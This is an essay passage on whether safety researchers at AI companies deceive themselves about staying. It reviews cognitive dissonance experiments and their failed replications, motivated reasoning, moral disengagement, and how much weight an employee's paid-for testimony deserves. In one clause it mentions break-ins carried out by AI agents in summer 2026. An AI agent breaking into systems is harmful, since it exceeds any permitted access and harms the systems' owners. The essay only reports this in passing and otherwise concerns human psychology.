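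Staff at AI companies would have less excuse than the Manhattan Project scientists, who worked for a government in the middle of a world war. Rotblat wasn't sure he would act differently a second time, because he thought people abandon their morals once the fighting starts. Most of his colleagues also lacked the intelligence that Chadwick had passed to him, so before Germany surrendered they may not have known that their reason for working on the bomb no longer held. AI staff work for private firms and can follow their rivals' progress in the news.

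The scientists at Los Alamos had no equity in their project. Curiosity, loyalty and career worries were enough to keep people there, so taking away AI employees' equity wouldn't necessarily make them leave. Equity does give AI employees one more motive to stay, but they also have more places to go. Rotblat needed permission from the security service to leave, and he gave up weapons research for medical physics. A safety researcher can resign from one company and do much the same work at another, as Leike did.

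## Cognitive dissonance: the theory and how well it has held up

Robert Wilson eventually decided that the argument that had kept him and his colleagues building the bomb was a rationalisation. The best-known explanation of why people produce such arguments is the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1957. Psychologists have recently failed to reproduce one of the theory's main results, and even the original version fits safety staff at AI companies less neatly than it seems to. It seems to fit because they believe AI could kill everyone yet work for a company that builds it, which suggests that they must have talked themselves into thinking this is justified.

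### What the theory says

Festinger used "cognition" to mean anything a person knows or believes, including what she knows about her own behaviour. Two cognitions are dissonant if, considering only those two, the opposite of one would follow from the other. "Smoking causes cancer" and "I smoke" are dissonant, since anyone going only by the first wouldn't smoke. Festinger thought that dissonance was unpleasant, much as hunger is, and that people try to get rid of it.

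Its strength depends on how important the conflicting beliefs are and on how much else supports the conduct. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, put this as a fraction. Let D be the sum of everything that clashes with what the person did, and C the sum of everything that supports it. Dissonance then rises and falls with:

D ÷ (D + C)

Say a smoker's fear of cancer has a weight of 6 and her enjoyment of smoking a weight of 2. The fraction is 6/8, or 75%. She can lower it in four ways:

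- She can change her conduct. If she gives up smoking, the conflict is over.
- She can change the belief. If she decides that the evidence about cancer is poor, D falls to almost nothing.
- She can add supporting beliefs, for example that smoking calms her nerves and keeps her thin. If these add 4 to C, the fraction falls to 6/12, or 50%.
- She can make the matter seem smaller by reflecting that everyone dies of something. If that cuts D from 6 to 2, the fraction is 2/4, which is also 50%.

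These weights are invented, and nobody knows how to measure real ones. Festinger expected people to change whatever was easiest to change. Someone who has acted in public can't undo the act, so she tends to change her beliefs.

### Three classic experiments

Festinger and his student James Carlsmith had Stanford students spend an hour on two very dull tasks, loading spools onto a tray and giving pegs a quarter turn. The experimenter then asked some of them, as a favour, to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun, and offered them either $1 or $20 (more than $200 today). The "next participant" actually worked for the experimenters. Afterwards an interviewer who didn't know what anyone had been paid asked the students how enjoyable the tasks had really been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

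Students who had told no lie gave an average rating of −0.45. Those who had lied for $20 gave −0.05, which was not significantly different, and those who had lied for $1 gave +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $1, unlike $20, is not a good reason to tell a small lie, so the students who were paid $1 made themselves more comfortable by deciding that they had hardly lied.

Each group had only 20 students, and the experimenters had dropped 11 of the original 71, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Two of the seven had admitted to the woman that the experiment was boring and that they had been hired to praise it. People like that are the least likely to change their minds, so dropping more of them from the $1 group may have made that group look more persuaded than it was.

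Jack Brehm (1956) asked 225 women to rate household goods such as toasters and radios, then let each woman choose one of two items to take home. When they rated everything again, they liked the item they had chosen more than before and the item they had turned down less. This change was largest when they had first given the two items similar ratings, which is when giving one up should cause the most conflict.

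Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills (1959) tested whether people like a group more when joining it takes more effort. They invited 63 women students to join a group that discussed sex. A third first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, a third read out milder words, and the rest read nothing. All of them then heard a recording of the group, a deliberately tedious conversation about the sexual behaviour of animals. The women who took the embarrassing test gave the discussion a total score of 97.6, against 81.8 after the mild test and 80.2 after none. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson (1966) got a similar result with electric shocks, which makes it less likely that the explicit passages had simply made the subject more interesting.

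Effort may matter less outside the laboratory. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on recent problems with the theory, draws on research that follows fraternity members through hazing. In one such study, Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas (2022) tracked 126 recruits to an American fraternity and found little evidence that harsher hazing made them more attached to the group.

### The trouble with choosing a toaster

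Brehm's design has a statistical flaw that went largely unnoticed for half a century. A woman's true liking might be 6 out of 8 for the toaster and 5 for the radio. Ratings are imprecise, and the first time she happens to give both 5.5. She picks the toaster because she prefers it. The second time, she rates them 6 and 5. The experimenter sees a new one-point gap and attributes it to the choice, although her liking for the two never changed.

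Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) tested this by having people rate the items twice before choosing. The gap still appeared, even though the later choice couldn't have altered the ratings.

Other researchers then looked for designs without the flaw. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan (2010) had people choose between holiday destinations they couldn't see, so that the choice couldn't reflect their tastes. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destination they believed they had picked. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies that avoided the flaw Chen and Risen identified and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing does seem to change preferences, but by less than the older studies suggested.

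A researcher who hesitated between two AI companies may therefore come to believe that the one she joined is more careful than it is. But if she praises the company a year later, some of that praise will repeat her original reason for choosing it.

### The failed replication

After the 1950s, most experimenters stopped varying the payment and instead varied how free participants were to refuse. They reasoned, as before, that someone who argues for a view she dislikes should feel more dissonance if she could have refused, because she can't excuse herself by saying she had to do it.

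Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and analysed data from 3,822. In most places, two groups wrote arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees. One was told to write them, and the other was told that the choice was completely up to them. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other topics the university might look into.

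Afterwards the students rated a fee increase from 1 to 9. Those who had freely argued for it averaged 2.60 and those who had been told to averaged 2.66, so freedom made no difference to their ratings. The students had noticed the difference in freedom, since the first group rated their freedom to decline at 6.50 and the second at 4.44.

The replication did find that arguing for higher fees made students more favorable to them, whether or not they had a choice. Their average was about half a point above the 2.14 of students who had written about other topics. Those who argued for higher fees also felt more conflicted while writing. The shift could be dissonance in Festinger's original sense, which was about inconsistency and didn't require a free choice. It could also be self-persuasion, if students who spent five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees found some of them decent. Among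 those who had freely argued for the increase, the ones who felt most conflicted liked it least. That fits poorly with the idea that discomfort pushes people to change their minds, although Vaidis and colleagues warn that they hadn't designed the study to test it.

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who defend the theory, pointed out that even the students given an instruction instead of a choice felt moderately free, so both groups may have felt dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered that participants without a choice in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, yet researchers had counted those studies as support for the theory.

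Pauer, Linner and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that students moved towards the position they had argued for only if they reported feeling free. This fits the theory, but it could also be because students who strongly oppose higher fees are more likely both to feel pushed into writing the essay and to keep their original view.

The older evidence can't settle the argument. Sleegers and colleagues reviewed 104 experiments that used the same essay method and found that they averaged about 17 people per group. Researchers need 86 per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. Registering plans in advance would have stopped the earlier teams from choosing whichever analysis gave the best result, but none of them had done so.

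Sleegers and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the theory, because they tried only one of the methods used to test it. They also varied how much freedom participants had, not how much they were paid, so the one-dollar result from 1959 still rests on a few dozen students.

### A prophecy that failed differently

Many people know the theory from the book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said aliens had warned her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954. No flood came. According to the book, her followers had made little effort to recruit before that night, but afterwards they clung to their belief and began seeking converts.

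Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues that this account is largely false. He worked partly from Festinger's own papers, which became available in early 2025, according to Bunk. Martin's followers had been writing to magazines, planning a book and lecturing visitors for months before the flood was due. Afterwards Martin recanted and the group broke up.

The researchers had also interfered. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When the aliens failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Charles Laughead, a follower whose preaching had cost him his job, went after him and said, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote her famous message only after this, claiming that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood.

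Kelly adds that later studies of failed prophecies mostly found less recruiting afterwards. A commenter in the forum discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* suggests that the three psychologists are a better example than the cult, since on Kelly's account they met contrary evidence and went out to win converts. The laboratory experiments don't depend on the book, so the theory still has support without it. But the book was the most vivid evidence that people believe something more strongly after the facts contradict it. Without it, there is less reason to expect a safety researcher to hold more tightly to a justification for staying after it fails, and she may drop it instead.

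### What an employee might say

Each way of reducing dissonance has a version that staff at an AI company could plausibly give.

| Way of reducing dissonance | What an employee might say | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Change the conduct | "I've moved from making the models stronger to making them safer." | The new job does less to speed up the next model |
| Change the belief | "The danger is smaller than I used to think." | New evidence about the models points that way |
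| Add supporting beliefs | "If we stopped, a less careful company would win." | Her company is more careful, and its taking part doesn't speed up the race too much |
| Make the matter seem smaller | "I'm one of thousands, so my part hardly counts." | Her share of the harm is small in absolute terms, not only as a fraction |

As the table shows, the theory can explain an employee who denies the danger, one who admits it and gives reasons for staying, and one who shrugs. It can also explain an employee who resigns, since she has changed her conduct. The theory would fit whatever Maya said, so we learn nothing about her from the fact that it fits. Sleegers and colleagues make the same complaint about the laboratory work, arguing that having so many ways to reduce dissonance may make the theory impossible to refute.

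It isn't clear that a safety researcher who thinks AI is dangerous has a conflict to resolve. A firefighter who hears someone inside a building can believe it may collapse and still go in without dissonance, because the danger is the reason for going in. Evan Hubinger's job is to look for a way to align superintelligence, so his belief that AI could kill everyone is a reason to do the job. Dissonance would have to come from other effects of his work, such as helping his employer sell a better product.

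The theory applies more directly to capabilities staff who share his fears. But the Anthropic employee who gives a 25% chance that his work there is "a horrible mistake" has evidently not argued away all his doubts.

A critic can answer that "my work makes things safer" is the belief that dissonance would produce. But if a researcher wrote that reason down before she applied, the discomfort of having the job can't have created it. She may still have looked for arguments in favour of a job she wanted, but that is motivated reasoning, which doesn't require dissonance.

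The findings that have held up support a more modest worry, that arguing for a position moves people a little towards it, whatever the mechanism. A safety researcher who explains her company's strategy to recruits every week may find it more convincing than she would have otherwise. But the students moved by only half a point on a nine-point scale, and they still disliked higher fees.

### Staff who admit the danger

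The most obvious way for a worried employee to feel better is to decide that AI isn't dangerous. Hubinger and Neel Nanda haven't done that. Both publicly give at least a 10% chance of extinction, which nobody would choose as a comforting number. Some safety researchers may still have lowered their estimates to a figure they can live with, perhaps from 40% to 10%, but we could only tell from a record of their earlier estimates.

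If dissonance has influenced these people, it must have acted mainly on their reasons for staying. They would keep the frightening belief and add others to balance it, as in the third row of the table. In the fraction, D stays the same and C grows.

Festinger and Carlsmith looked for this in their experiment. They had told the students that praising the tasks was necessary for the research, so a student could justify the lie by deciding that the research was important. Students in the $1 group did rate its scientific value more highly than those in the $20 group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the difference between the $1 group and students who hadn't lied was weaker still. The study therefore offers only weak evidence for the kind of justification that safety staff would have to be using.

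### What high pay should do

People who suspect safety staff of self-deception usually point to the money. They assume an incentive account of belief, in which people come to believe what it is in their interest to believe, and are more likely to do so the more they stand to lose.

Dissonance theory predicts the reverse. Pay counts as a reason for the conduct, so it belongs in C. If an employee's doubts have a weight of 6, pay with a weight of 2 puts the fraction at 75%, while pay with a weight of 18 lowers it to 25%. The pressure to change her beliefs is greatest when the pay is barely enough to make her take the job. Beyond that point, more money gives her a better excuse, so she needs fewer other reasons.

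The students who were paid $20 told a stranger that the tasks were fun but went on thinking that they weren't. A very well-paid employee might likewise repeat her company's arguments without coming to believe them. Tom, the invented evaluator who stays for his unvested shares, would be an example if he admits to himself why he stays. He would then be giving his public reason for other people's benefit. On this theory, self-persuasion is more likely in a researcher who earns a modest salary at a safety non-profit whose work also helps the companies.

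The $20 paid for a harmless fib, but an employee who thinks "I'm risking everyone's life for money" may feel worse because of the money. In that case the money adds to her dissonance, and higher pay increases the pressure to justify staying, which is also what the incentive account would predict. A test of the theory therefore has to ask employees beforehand whether they regard money as an acceptable reason for doing this work, or the theory will again fit every result.

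For those who do, a researcher could use vesting dates to tell the two accounts apart. Two colleagues might have the same job and pay, but one receives her last large block of shares in March and the other has to wait another year. An outside researcher could ask both, anonymously, in February and again in the summer, how likely a catastrophe is and how much their own work reduces the risk.

After March, the first colleague no longer has to stay to get her shares. If she stays anyway, she has lost one of her best justifications for staying, so dissonance theory predicts she will start to rate the value of her work more highly. The incentive account predicts she will rate it lower, because less money now depends on her believing in it. The second colleague's answers show how opinions were changing anyway. The two predictions would be easiest to tell apart among people who sell their shares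 once they get them, since anyone who keeps them still gains when the company does well.

The researcher would also have to follow up with the people who leave. Suppose five employees rate the value of their work at 4 out of 10 and five rate it at 8, for an average of 6. If the first five collect their shares and resign, the average among those who remain rises to 8, which looks like dissonance although nobody has changed their mind.

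## Motivated reasoning and moral disengagement

In motivated reasoning, the wish to reach a conclusion affects what evidence a person looks for and how she weighs it. It can start before she has done anything she needs to justify, whereas dissonance starts afterward. For example, before she applies, a researcher who badly wants to work at Anthropic may start persuading herself that working there is justified.

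### How people reach the answer they want

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a certain conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a "dispassionate observer", and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias enters as they build the case, when they remember facts that support it and overlook others they also know, without noticing. If they had wanted the opposite conclusion, they might have made an equally good case for that.

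In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Caffeine consumption made no difference among men, who had nothing to fear, or among women when the article described the risks as mild. In a later study, readers with something to fear still recognised the strong parts of the research as strong, but rated them lower than other readers did.

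If Kunda is right, intelligence and expertise don't protect people from motivated reasoning. A safety researcher knows about faults her team has caught and mistakes her rivals have made, so she can build a case for staying that would satisfy most outsiders. Someone who knew less might fail to build one and have to admit that she wanted the job for other reasons. The researcher also knows more facts that count against staying, and people with a stake in an issue often think about it more carefully. But they may still be biased, because they may direct most of that care at the arguments they dislike. Kunda admitted that the evidence that people selectively recall facts supporting the conclusion they want was "by no means ironclad".

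Maya's wish to stay may affect her reasoning only by influencing which question she asks. Kunda describes an experiment in which some people were asked whether they were extraverted and others whether they were introverted. The first group remembered more of their own outgoing behaviour. Similarly, Maya will remember faults she has fixed if she asks whether her work makes the models safer, but other things if she asks whether it speeds up the next model. A critic who asks whether Maya is making excuses will probably find signs of that too.

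The psychologist Thomas Gilovich noticed that when people want to believe a claim, they ask "Can I believe this?" and accept it on a little supporting evidence. When they don't want to believe it, they ask "Must I believe this?" and reject it if they find a single flaw in the evidence.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this idea in 1992. In one experiment, people judged which of two students was more intelligent, having been led to dislike one of them. They needed less information to decide that the disliked student was the less intelligent than to decide that he was the more intelligent. In another experiment, people dipped a strip of paper in their saliva, supposedly to test for an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Those who believed this meant they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

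Checking bad news more than good news can badly distort research. Suppose Maya has a new method for catching deceptive models. It is useless, but has a 20% chance of passing any one experiment by luck. If she accepts the first result whatever it is, she has a 20% chance of being wrong about the method. If she accepts a pass at once but reruns a failure up to twice, in case something went wrong, that chance rises to 49%, even though each rerun might look reasonable to a colleague.

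### Experiments that put people on a side

Lawyers tend to be too optimistic about their own cases. Working for a client may cause this optimism, but Spamann (2024) notes that lawyers choose which side to work for, so they may take a case because they already believe in the client. Employees at AI companies also choose their employer, so their belief in it could have either explanation. To separate the two explanations, experimenters have to assign people to sides.

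In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. They randomly assigned one person in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other to be the defendant, and gave both the same documents. Each person guessed what a judge who had read those documents had awarded, and then the pair tried to agree on a settlement. When people learned their role before reading the documents, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Their interests during the bargaining were the same in both conditions, so the difference must have come from how they had read the case.

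In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the same lawsuit with 98 business students and rewarded accurate guesses of the judge's award. The judge had awarded $30,560, and plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more on average than defendants. Among students who first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was only $4,676, which suggests that the others had overlooked evidence and were not simply bluffing. In earlier experiments, people whom the researchers had warned about the bias expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

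The effect on settlements is less certain than the gap in opinions. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Knowing their role in advance again made people less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller, and a statistical comparison favoured no effect over a real one. They still considered the replication successful. Legal training doesn't seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky, who tested 468 law students, report that earlier studies had also found it in lawyers.

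A safety researcher judging whether her company is careful also has mixed evidence and a stake in the answer. Unlike the students, she will never learn what an impartial judge decided, and she has years, rather than half an hour, to change her mind.

Auditors are a closer match, because their job is to be impartial about a company that pays them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five sets of accounts that the rules didn't clearly cover. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. These auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice, and their consent form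 had "bias" in its title. But the cases were hypothetical, and when the auditors made their own valuations, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

In a second experiment, people who were not auditors acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. Afterwards, each agent gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to that of independent experts, which was $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

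Tying the agents' pay to the sale price made no significant difference. With only 56 agents divided among three kinds of pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But in a third experiment, the gap between the two sides was still $5.2 million even though no agent earned anything from the client's success. Working for someone seems to have been enough to create the gap. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) likewise proposes a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

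A safety researcher may be loyal to more than one group, though. An evaluator whose team gets credit for finding faults has a reason to see danger in a model, even if her employer would like her to see less. The experiments don't show which loyalty would affect her judgment more.

Employees who explain their company's strategy to recruits or journalists are more like debaters. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied international debating competitions in *Self-Persuasion* (2022). The organisers assigned sides at random, and the debaters knew this. Even so, debaters' answers to factual questions about the topic leaned towards their assigned side, and they were more confident that their side was right. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and when the researchers paid ten times as much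 for accurate answers. Unlike debaters, who may argue the opposite side the next week, employees may defend the same company for years. Their bias could grow over that time, or events could correct it.

People can also protect a comfortable belief by not finding out whether it is true. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang let people choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 each. About 74% chose the equal split. In another version, people chose between $6 and $5 for themselves without seeing what the stranger would get. There was an even chance that the $6 option was better for the stranger too, and they could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44% never clicked. When the $6 option was bad for the stranger, only 38% chose the equal split. Linh Vu and colleagues pooled later experiments of this kind in 2023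 and found that 40% of people avoided the information, which made generous choices about 16 percentage points less common.

Helen, the evaluator whose managers file her reports unread, might be in this position. If she could ask what happened to her last ten reports but never does, she can go on sincerely believing that they matter. She may never have thought to ask, just as some people in the experiment may have ignored the button because they weren't interested. But asking would take as little effort as clicking the button, and she stays only because she believes her reports matter.

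A bias as large as those in these experiments would matter most in close cases. The sellers' agents valued the company about a quarter higher than the experts did. Suppose Maya overestimates the good she adds by the same proportion, though the figure may not apply to her. If her replacement would be just like her, she adds 0.8 units of good and 1 unit of harm. She would count the good as 1 unit, so a job that does slightly more harm than good would seem to do equal amounts of each. But if her replacement would do only half as much safety work, she adds 4.4 units of good, which is far more than the harm with or without the bias.

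### When people start from different beliefs

Much apparent motivated reasoning may be ordinary reasoning by people who started with different beliefs. An early study found that smokers were less convinced than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. They may not have wanted to believe it, but they may also have thought beforehand that smoking was fairly safe.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised this objection in 2020 to research on politics. In a typical study, people see evidence that either supports or contradicts their party's position, and researchers treat a more favourable assessment of the supporting evidence as a sign of motivated reasoning. But supporters of different parties also have different beliefs about the facts, and those beliefs alone would make them assess the evidence differently. Edwards and Smith (1996) studied people's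 tendency to scrutinise arguments more closely when they conflict with existing beliefs, which isn't necessarily a fault.

Suppose half of all reports on whether a company's safety work helps are sound and reach the right answer. The other half are worthless, and their answers are no better than a coin toss. A new report says the work doesn't help. An insider who was 80% sure that it does should now think there is a 71% chance that the report is worthless. An outsider who was only 20% sure should put that chance at 38%. Both have reasoned correctly, even though the insider looks defensive. But she would be making a mistake if she didn't also lower her confidence that the work helps, from 80% to 57%.

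This objection applies to the smokers and to a 1979 study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found more faults in research that contradicted their view. It also applies to the saliva test, although participants got good or bad news at random. Most people expect to be healthy, so bad news was more surprising and deserved more checking. The objection is weaker against the caffeine study, because men presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but didn't show the pattern.

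This objection hardly applies to the experiments that assigned people a side. The plaintiffs and defendants got their roles at random, so their beliefs were similar on average before they learned which side they were on. The same is true of the auditors and the debaters. Dana's experiment tested whether people avoid information, not how they judge it. After spending time on one side's case, the debaters and the agents may still have relied on the arguments that came to mind most easily. If so, their bias didn't come from wanting a particular conclusion, but their conclusions were just as unreliable.

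In a later paper, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand accounted for people's earlier factual beliefs and still found that political loyalty affected reasoning. They found no evidence that it affected better reasoners more. So there is little reason to assume that clever safety researchers deceive themselves more than other people do, though being clever won't necessarily stop them from doing it.

An insider who rejects a critical report may be relying on what she already believed. That doesn't fully clear her of motivated reasoning, because she may have formed the earlier belief while she was hoping for a job. Her views from before she had any stake would be better evidence. Outside critics may be biased too, since someone who has spent years calling safety staff hypocrites also has a position to defend.

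### Bandura's moral disengagement

Even someone who sees the facts clearly can find a way not to feel guilty about them. The psychologist Albert Bandura, whose best-known account is *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), thought that people usually avoid doing harm because they would condemn themselves for it. He described eight ways of switching off that self-condemnation. Four of them resemble things that AI employees say or might say:

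- **Advantageous comparison** with something worse is what "better us than a less careful company" offers.
- **Displaced responsibility** puts the blame on whoever is in charge. An employee might say that executives decide what to release, or that only governments can slow the race.
- **Diffused responsibility** spreads the blame over so many people that nobody feels much of it. "I'm one of thousands" is an example.
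- **Euphemism** gives harmful conduct a milder name. "Pushing the frontier" can mean building something that the speaker thinks might kill everyone.

The staff's main reason for staying, "I can do more from the inside," fits a fifth mechanism, moral justification, which presents harmful conduct as serving a good purpose. "Someone else would do my job" doesn't fit any of the five as neatly. Hubinger's statement that AI could kill all humans is the opposite of a euphemism.

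Some experimental evidence supports diffused responsibility. In 1975 Bandura and two colleagues had students punish other people's poor decisions with what they thought were electric shocks. The students chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for the punishment. Dana and colleagues ran a version of their game in which two people chose at once, and the stranger lost out only if both chose the selfish option, so either person could have guaranteed the stranger a fair share. Even so, 65% chose the selfish option, compared with 26% of people who decided alone.

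But a reason can match one of Bandura's devices and still be good. Foresters who burn undergrowth in spring say that a small fire now is better than a huge one in August. This is an advantageous comparison, and it is often true. Anyone who chooses the lesser of two evils has to compare it with the greater one, so a good reason for staying will often sound like moral disengagement. Ruth, whose work prevents harm, and Paul, who is only looking for an excuse, could both justify staying by comparing their company with a careless rival.

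One of Bandura's questionnaires for children, from 1996, has the same difficulty. A child who agrees that stealing a little money is not too serious compared with stealing a lot gets a higher score for moral disengagement, but courts also treat small thefts as less serious. The questionnaire is still useful, because children with high scores behave worse on average. But everyone already agrees that stealing is wrong. Whether safety staff do harm by staying is disputed, so a critic who calls them morally disengaged has assumed the answer, as Bulver did. Some of the computer science students whose explanations the *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* study classed as moral disengagement may also have been right.

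The theory can still predict which employees use these devices most. Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo (2005) surveyed staff at three American prisons that carried out executions. The executioners agreed most with justifications for the death penalty and with statements that denied personal responsibility. The staff who comforted prisoners and families rejected such statements. If AI companies are similar, capabilities staff should rely on these devices more than safety staff. However, the prison staff may have ended up in different jobs because they already had different views.

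## Does being paid to hold a belief discredit it?

When an executioner says that the death penalty is justified, most people will want better evidence than his word, because his job gives him a reason to think so. Many people treat safety staff the same way. Maya's company pays her well, so they give little weight to her belief that her work there makes AI safer. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief deserves less trust because of what caused it. In full, it goes:

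1. Maya gains if she believes that her staying makes AI safer.
2. Because she gains, she would probably believe it whether or not it was true.
3. So her believing it is little evidence that it is true.
4. Once she realises this, she should be less confident of it herself.

The second premise doesn't follow from the first. A cardiologist earns her living by treating blocked arteries and would have to find other work if she stopped believing they cause heart attacks. Nobody thinks this discredits cardiology, because doctors have tested the belief in many ways and would probably have noticed by now if it were false. Maya gets much less feedback. She can't compare her company with a copy of it that never hired her, so she could be wrong about her own usefulness for years.

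### What the cause of a belief can show

Guy Kahane set out the general form of these arguments in "Evolutionary Debunking Arguments" (2011). He was writing about whether evolution undermines our moral beliefs, but the form fits any belief. The first premise identifies what caused the belief, and the second is that this cause is "off-track", meaning it doesn't respond to whether the belief is true. If both premises are true, and the person has no other grounds for the belief, she isn't justified in holding it.

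A belief that someone is paid to hold may still be true. If a thermometer is stuck at 20°C, you can't learn the room's temperature from it, but the room may happen to be at 20°C. When you find out that it's stuck, you should go back to whatever you thought before you looked, not conclude that the room must be hotter or colder. In the same way, if Maya would say she was useful whether or not she was, an outsider should ignore her claim but shouldn't take it as a sign that she is useless.

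Most people's beliefs have some cause unrelated to whether they are true. The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, where he came to accept a sharp distinction between statements true by their meaning and statements true because of how the world is. He noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, and he thought he would have too if he had gone there. In "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), Roger White doubted that discovering such a cause does much by itself to discredit a belief. He thought much of the worry was about disagreement, since Cohen knew that equally able people had reached the opposite view.

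In "Irrelevant Influences" (2018), Katia Vavova proposes that a person should lower her confidence to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. Being unable to prove she is right isn't enough, because hardly anyone can prove that about any belief. "Independent" means that she has to set aside the reasoning under suspicion, so Maya can't answer that her work is obviously useful.

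The valuation experiments found that people lean towards whichever side they work for. This gives Maya some independent evidence that she may overestimate her own usefulness, which is a reason to lower her estimate somewhat but not to abandon it.

An outsider may have only Maya's word to go on, while Maya also has what she has seen at work. If she publishes a fault she found and the method she used to fix it, outsiders can check the method, and her pay matters much less. Her pay could still have affected which results she published and which questions she never looked into.

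### What an employee's word is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that Maya's staying helps and that it doesn't. He also thinks that safety staff would say "my staying helps" with a probability of 0.95 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. When Maya says it, his new estimate should be:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 54%

So her statement changes his estimate by only four percentage points. The result depends mainly on how often staff would say it if it were false. If they would say it only half the time, his estimate would rise to 66%, and if only a fifth of the time, to 83%. If they would say it just as often either way, like the stuck thermometer, he would stay at 50%. Nobody has measured how often safety staff would say it if it were false, so anyone who trusts or dismisses what they say is guessing at that number.

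He would learn much more if Maya said that her staying didn't help. If she must say one or the other, the same figures imply a 0.05 probability that she would say this if her staying helps, and 0.2 if it doesn't. His estimate of the probability that it helps would fall from 50% to 20%.

Suppose instead that ten people on Maya's team all tell him the team helps, and the same probabilities apply to each. If they had made up their minds independently, his estimate would rise to about 85%. But they work for the same company, own shares in it and talk to each other every day, so if one of them is wrong, the others probably are too. The other nine opinions may therefore add very little to what he learned from the first.

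### Is the danger itself a sales pitch?

Evan Hubinger believes that AI could kill everyone, and that his employer is doing what it can about the danger. His belief about his employer makes his job easier to defend, but the belief that AI could kill everyone makes it harder and gives governments a reason to restrict what his company sells. Staff are therefore less likely to say that AI is this dangerous if it isn't true. If they have a 60% chance of calling the danger serious when it is, and a 20% chance when it isn't, hearing them call it serious should raise an undecided outsider's estimate of the probability that it is from 50% to 75%.

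Safety staff do benefit somewhat from the danger, because a company with harmless models wouldn't need them. Capabilities staff don't have that reason to exaggerate it. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining and, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), left before any of his shares had vested. His warning is therefore better evidence than a similar one from a safety team.

Some critics think the warnings are good for business. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) interprets them as a claim that the insiders' work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* notes that in 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, then released it without disaster. That example was more persuasive when the article appeared in April 2026 than after the break-ins by AI agents that summer.

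Others suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, then White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the attack but judged that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their fear. Safety advocates also found Anthropic's leaked draft bill too weak, which would be surprising if the company wanted heavy rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

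Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that all these stories are "clearly false". He points out that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey were mostly academics. Their median estimate of the risk was 10%, and 72% of them wanted safety research to get more priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and runs an AI company, isn't worried.

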